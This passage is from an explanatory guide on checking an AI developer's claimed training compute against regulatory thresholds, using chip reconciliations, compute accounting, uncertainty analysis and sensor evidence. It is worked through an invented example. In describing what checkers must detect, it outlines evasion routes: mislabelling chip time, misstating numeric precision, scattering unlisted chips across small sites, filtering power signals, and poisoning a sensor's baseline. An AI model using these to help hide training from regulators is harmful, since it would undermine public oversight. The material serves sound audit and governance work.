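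The checker should therefore use the cluster bound for pretraining and calculate a separate bound for generated data. To be safe, the second bound should start with every chip the developer controls that can run the model, at any site. Serving logs could lower it if they separate users' requests from the developer's own, but until the checker has seen those logs, the half of OpenAI's fleet that serves users has to stay in the count.

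## Drawing up the reconciliation and judging the differences

Once a checker has traced the purchases, counted the chips and read the rental contracts, they can draw up what accountants call a reconciliation. One side adds up the chip-days the developer had, and the other adds up what the developer says it did with them.

### A complete example

The developer in this example and all its figures are invented. The developer uses only H100s and claims to have trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold, in 90 days.

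| Line | Chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 120,000 | Purchase orders and invoices |
| Ordered but not delivered | −8,000 | Receiving reports and carriers' records |
| Retired | −2,000 | Sales invoices and recycling certificates |
| Rented from others | +40,000 | Leases and monthly bills |
| Rented to others | −25,000 | Contracts and the tenants' own records |
| Controlled by the developer | 125,000 | |

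For simplicity, we assume that all these changes happened before the run began. The developer then had 125,000 chips for 90 days, or 11.25 million chip-days. At full speed, the chips could have done 9.6 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit or 1.9 × 10^27 in 8-bit, so the claim is easily possible. At 40% utilisation, the claimed run needs about 1.46 million chip-days, which is 13% of the total.

The developer gives the following account of its chip time.

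| Use | Chip-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed run | 1.46 million | 13% |
| Serving users | 5.06 million | 45% |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 3.04 million | 27% |
| Other released models | 0.56 million | 5% |
| Idle or in repair | 1.13 million | 10% |
| Total | 11.25 million | 100% |

The split is believable for the months of a large run.

### What would have to be wrong

Now suppose the developer really used 10^26 FLOP. At the same utilisation, it would have needed another 1.46 million chip-days.

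The developer could have found the extra chip time by mislabelling how its listed chips were used. Another 13% of the fleet's time would have to be in the wrong row, which is 29% of the time the developer attributes to serving users, or about 15% of all time outside the claimed run. Alternatively, it could have used chips that aren't on the list, and about 16,250 running for the full 90 days would have been enough.

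The developer might also have needed no extra chips or time. If it trained in 8-bit and said it had used 16-bit, the 1.46 million chip-days would produce 10^26 operations at 40% of the 8-bit peak. Reaching 40% would take very good engineering, but it is possible.

An inspector who read the serial number of every chip on the list would count exactly 125,000 in all these cases. Even if the suppliers' sales records ruled out unlisted chips, the developer could still have mislabelled its chip time or misstated the precision. Settling this claim therefore also requires evidence of how the developer used the chips.

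### Compute accounting

The missing step is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart proposed for data centres. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to test whether the declared uses add up to nearly all the computing the chips did.

The simplest method converts each declared job into the chip-hours it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

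The checker assumes a high utilisation so that the developer can't pass off a hidden run as inefficiency. This can be unfair to an honest developer. At an assumed 60%, the claimed run accounts for only 0.98 million chip-days. If it really ran at 40%, the developer has nearly half a million chip-days that it can't explain. To reduce false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice, and perhaps helping the developer to reach it.

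Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but this is difficult because the energy used per operation depends on the type of work. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so the hardware does more operations than the model needs. The checker has to limit how much repetition the developer can claim.

The remaining method compares a chip's power draw or network traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

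All three methods depend on the declared jobs being real. A developer could invent jobs, or pad its code with pointless instructions to use up chip-hours. One defence is to rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results, but Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" because it needs computers that both sides trust.

For rented chips, the cloud company can do much of the accounting. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the company adds up each customer's jobs from its allocation logs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. The invented developer's 40,000 rented chips should come to 86.4 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the cloud company billed for 95 million, the developer rented about 4,000 more chips than it listed. Nobody runs such audits for export controls yet, and a customer could evade them by splitting its work among several cloud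 companies unless those companies shared information.

Suppose the checker gets the developer's scheduler logs, serving logs and power records, and they support most of its account.

| Use | Declared chip-days | Chip-days with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed run | 1.46 million | 1.46 million |
| Serving users | 5.06 million | 4.85 million |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 3.04 million | 2.70 million |
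| Other released models | 0.56 million | 0.56 million |
| Idle or in repair | 1.13 million | 0.85 million |
| Total | 11.25 million | 10.42 million |

That leaves 0.83 million chip-days, or 7.4%, without evidence. If the developer had used all of them on the same model, in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, the true total would be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still below California's threshold. In 8-bit at the same utilisation, it would be 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. The logs don't cover this chip time, so the precision is unknown and a cautious checker has to assume 8-bit, the faster of the two.

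The serving row would be easier to accept if its chips were physically unsuited to training. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such groups can answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a large distributed training run. They could still generate training data, so the checker could rule out only their use for pretraining.

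### How much difference to tolerate

No reconciliation of this size will balance exactly, so the checker needs to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. A fixed percentage works badly. An accountant might accept 5%, but here 5% of the chip-days is enough for 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, almost twice the EU threshold.

The checker does better to start from the difference between the claim and the threshold, convert it into chip-days, and divide by the developer's total chip-days. The table shows the results for several possible claims by the same developer, assuming the chips run at 40% of the peak rate in each precision.

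| Claimed compute | Distance to 10^26 FLOP | Share of chip-days, 16-bit | Share of chip-days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 23% | 12% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 13% | 6.5% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

A developer that claims 10^25 can leave a fifth of its 16-bit chip time unexplained without raising the possibility that it crossed the threshold, but a developer that claims 9.5 × 10^25 has to explain nearly all of that time.

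These percentages assume that mislabelled time is the only problem. A developer could pass both tests by combining less mislabelling with fewer unlisted chips. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer for this, for example by halving the limit for each test. In 16-bit, the developer that claims 5 × 10^25 would then have to keep its unexplained time below 6.5%, and the checker would look for 8,100 unlisted chips instead of 16,250. The developer's 7.4% is slightly too high, so it would need evidence for about 100,000 more chip-days.

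The tolerance also shrinks relative to capacity as the fleet grows. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 1.46 million chip-days is 0.9% of 90-day capacity, and probably no one's logs are that complete. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring chips from outside leaves wide margins of error, and recommend it mainly where a small undeclared share would not be a serious concern.

The claim may be imprecise too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses an indicator that requires hardware hours to only one significant figure. The invented run took 35.1 million chip-hours, which a developer could report as 40 million. A checker who saw only the rounded number would know the run took between 35 and 45 million chip-hours, or 5.0 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the claim has a range, the checker should measure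 the distance to the threshold from the upper end of that range.

### Carrying uncertainty through the sum

The figure of 0.83 million unexplained chip-days comes from adding and subtracting lines that are each slightly uncertain. Suppose the checker is 90% confident that each line is right to within the following amounts.

| Line | Uncertainty in chip-days |
|---|---|
| Undelivered chips | ±180,000 |
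| Retired chips | ±90,000 |
| Chips rented from others | ±180,000 |
| Chips rented to others | ±90,000 |
| Serving users | ±300,000 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | ±200,000 |
| All other uses | ±100,000 |

The most cautious approach is to assume that all the errors go in the same direction. They then add up to 1.14 million chip-days, so the unexplained time could be as much as 1.97 million. That is more than the 1.46 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need in addition to the claimed run, so the checker could not clear the developer even if the run used 16-bit arithmetic.

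That approach is usually too pessimistic, because independent errors partly cancel. The usual way to combine such errors is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root. This gives ±0.47 million, so the unexplained time is probably between 0.36 million and 1.30 million chip-days. In 16-bit at 40% utilisation, even the upper figure would bring the true total to only 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

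A simulation, like the one Epoch AI ran for CoreWeave, does the same job and works better for lopsided ranges. A computer picks a random value for each line from its range, calculates the unexplained time, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, if the errors follow a bell curve, about 1% of the repetitions would leave enough time for the developer to have reached 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit, and about 60% would leave enough in 8-bit.

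This 1% is the chance that enough time was unaccounted for. The simulation can't estimate the chance that the developer secretly used that time for training.

The simulation can also be badly wrong if several lines share a source of error. Suppose the 125,000 chips are spread equally over ten sites and each site's count could be off by 10%. If someone counted each site separately, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving the total uncertain by about 4,000 chips, or 3%. But if all ten counts rely on the same assumption, such as the power each chip uses, and that assumption is 10% off, every count is wrong in the same direction and the total is off by 12,500 chips. Over 90 days that is 1.1 million chip-days, about three-quarters of what the developer would need to reach the threshold.

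Most of Epoch AI's estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips start from the same model of how many chips Nvidia sold. If that model overestimates sales by 10%, the counts for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google will all be too high, and adding them up would not reduce the percentage error.

In the example, the serving and experiment figures might come from logs that leave out the time chips spend restarting between jobs. The two errors then have to be added before squaring, which raises the overall uncertainty from ±0.47 million to ±0.58 million. That increase nearly triples the share of repetitions in which the developer could have reached 10^26 in 16-bit, from 1.3% to almost 4%.

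To avoid this mistake, the checker should list the assumptions behind each line. In a simulation, the checker should draw one value for each shared assumption per repetition and use it in every line that depends on that assumption. A shared error can partly cancel when one line is subtracted from another, for example if the developer's records overstate both the chips it rented in and the chips it rented out.

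### What a difference might mean

Most differences have an innocent explanation and a worrying one, and the sum itself looks the same either way.

| Finding | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations | Next evidence to seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim above the ceiling | A longer run, a faster precision, work on someone else's chips, or software that overcounts operations | An exaggerated claim, or hardware left off the list | Job logs, precision settings and hardware counters |
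| Listed chips that are missing | Repairs, transfers, or chips still in boxes | Resale, smuggling or a secret site | Repair tickets, shipping papers and a larger sample |
| Chips that aren't on the list | Loans, warranty replacements or a subsidiary's purchases | A hidden cluster | Suppliers' sales records, subsidiaries' registers and power bills |
| Large unexplained remainder | Low utilisation, unlogged experiments or idle chips | An undeclared run, or a declared run that was larger than stated | Scheduler and serving logs, hardware counters and staff interviews |
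| Stock that jumps near the run | A new cluster, or records that someone updates only once a quarter | Backdated entries, or chips moved to an affiliate for the period | Old backups of the register, daily power logs and the other party's records |

A large remainder is probably the most common of these findings, and poor record-keeping alone can produce one. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of large GPU clusters inside Nvidia. Training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, when a healthy level would have been 35% to 50%. Nobody had measured utilisation for 80% of the GPU-hours. Since even Nvidia had such gaps, a checker shouldn't treat missing utilisation figures as a sign of guilt.

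Low utilisation can also make a truthfully reported run look like a larger one. At 20% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes as many chip-days as a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40%.

Hardware counters can help tell them apart. Pedersen and colleagues use a counter that records how often a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are busy, and adjust the result for the chip's clock speed. In controlled tests, the method predicted utilisation to within about two percentage points after a correction. Agreement was weaker on 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78 between the counters and the utilisation that the training software reported.

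Software errors caused some of that disagreement. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation but the counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's operations. A developer that relied on such software could in good faith claim about twice the compute it had used, which might exceed the ceiling. The counters don't distinguish 16-bit from 8-bit work, so the checker still needs separate evidence of the precision.

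Sensors could in future test a developer's claim that the unexplained chips were idle or serving users. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil of wire around the supply cable to measure the current flowing into a GPU. A detector trained only on readings from idling and serving flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When the GPU switched between serving and hidden training, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

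It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on the roughly 56,000 chips that serve the invented developer's users would raise more than 6,000 false alarms an hour, so a checker would have to monitor a sample of chips or wait for repeated alarms. A worse problem is that an operator who secretly trains during the initial recording can cause the monitor to classify training as normal. The sensors also have to be in place before the run, so they can't help check a past run that took place without them.

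Measuring a whole building's power is less intrusive but easier to defeat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a regular rhythm in the power draw that training steps produce and serving users does not. An operator could remove this signal by filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm.

Unlisted chips can matter to the checker even when they are a small share of the developer's fleet. xAI reportedly built a data centre in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate. That is only about 2% of xAI's fleet, but almost three-quarters of the 16,250 H100s that the invented developer would need to reach 10^26 FLOP.

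Spreading 16,250 chips over several sites would make them harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Satellites should therefore be able to find a single site with all 16,250 chips, but they might miss three sites with about 5,400 each.

A sudden jump in a developer's recorded chip stock may come from the type of record. Epoch AI bases its xAI estimates mainly on when data-centre capacity came online, and warns that this makes the numbers rise in steps, often later than the chips arrived. If a checker's records show 20,000 new chips the day after the training run ended, the chips may already have been working for weeks, and the ceiling on the run's compute would then be too low. Daily power readings from the weeks before and after the recorded date would show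 when the chips started running.

The checker has options between accepting an explanation and accusing the developer. Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps for ambiguous findings in international agreements, and the milder ones suit an ordinary audit. The checker first asks for clarification, then investigates the site or team in more depth. If that fails, the checker asks for more intrusive access, such as access to the code. In extreme cases, the authorities could demand that the developer switch off some clusters during the investigation, though this would be very expensive. They could also impose partial penalties to deter developers from hiding one large violation in several small ambiguities.

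Interviews with staff can also help the checker decide which records to read first. If the developer attributes 45% of its chip time to serving users but the head of the serving team remembers having a third, the checker can start with the serving logs.

### Wording the conclusion

A checker's report should give the period, the hardware it covers and the assumptions behind the result. It should say that a claim is "consistent with" the records, because "confirmed" would imply that the checker knows what the chips computed. For the same reason, it should use "unexplained" rather than "hidden" for chip time with no evidence of how it was used.

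A refutation can be short. If the invented developer had claimed 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the checker could write:

> The listed chips could have done at most 1.9 × 10^27 operations in the 90 days, even at their full 8-bit rate, so they could not have done the claimed 3 × 10^27. Either the claimed figure is wrong, or it includes other chips or a longer period.

The actual claim of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs more care:

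> The developer controlled about 125,000 H100s during the 90 days (90% range: 122,000 to 128,000). The claimed training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with this hardware and would have taken about 13% of its available time at 40% utilisation. Logs support the developer's account of about 93% of the available time. The other 7% (90% range: 3% to 12%) is unexplained. If the developer had used it to train the same model in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, the total would probably still have been below 10^26 FLOP. In 8-bit, the total could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. There is no evidence that the developer used this time for training, but the records don't rule it out. These findings assume that the developer had no chips beyond those in its own records and its suppliers' records.
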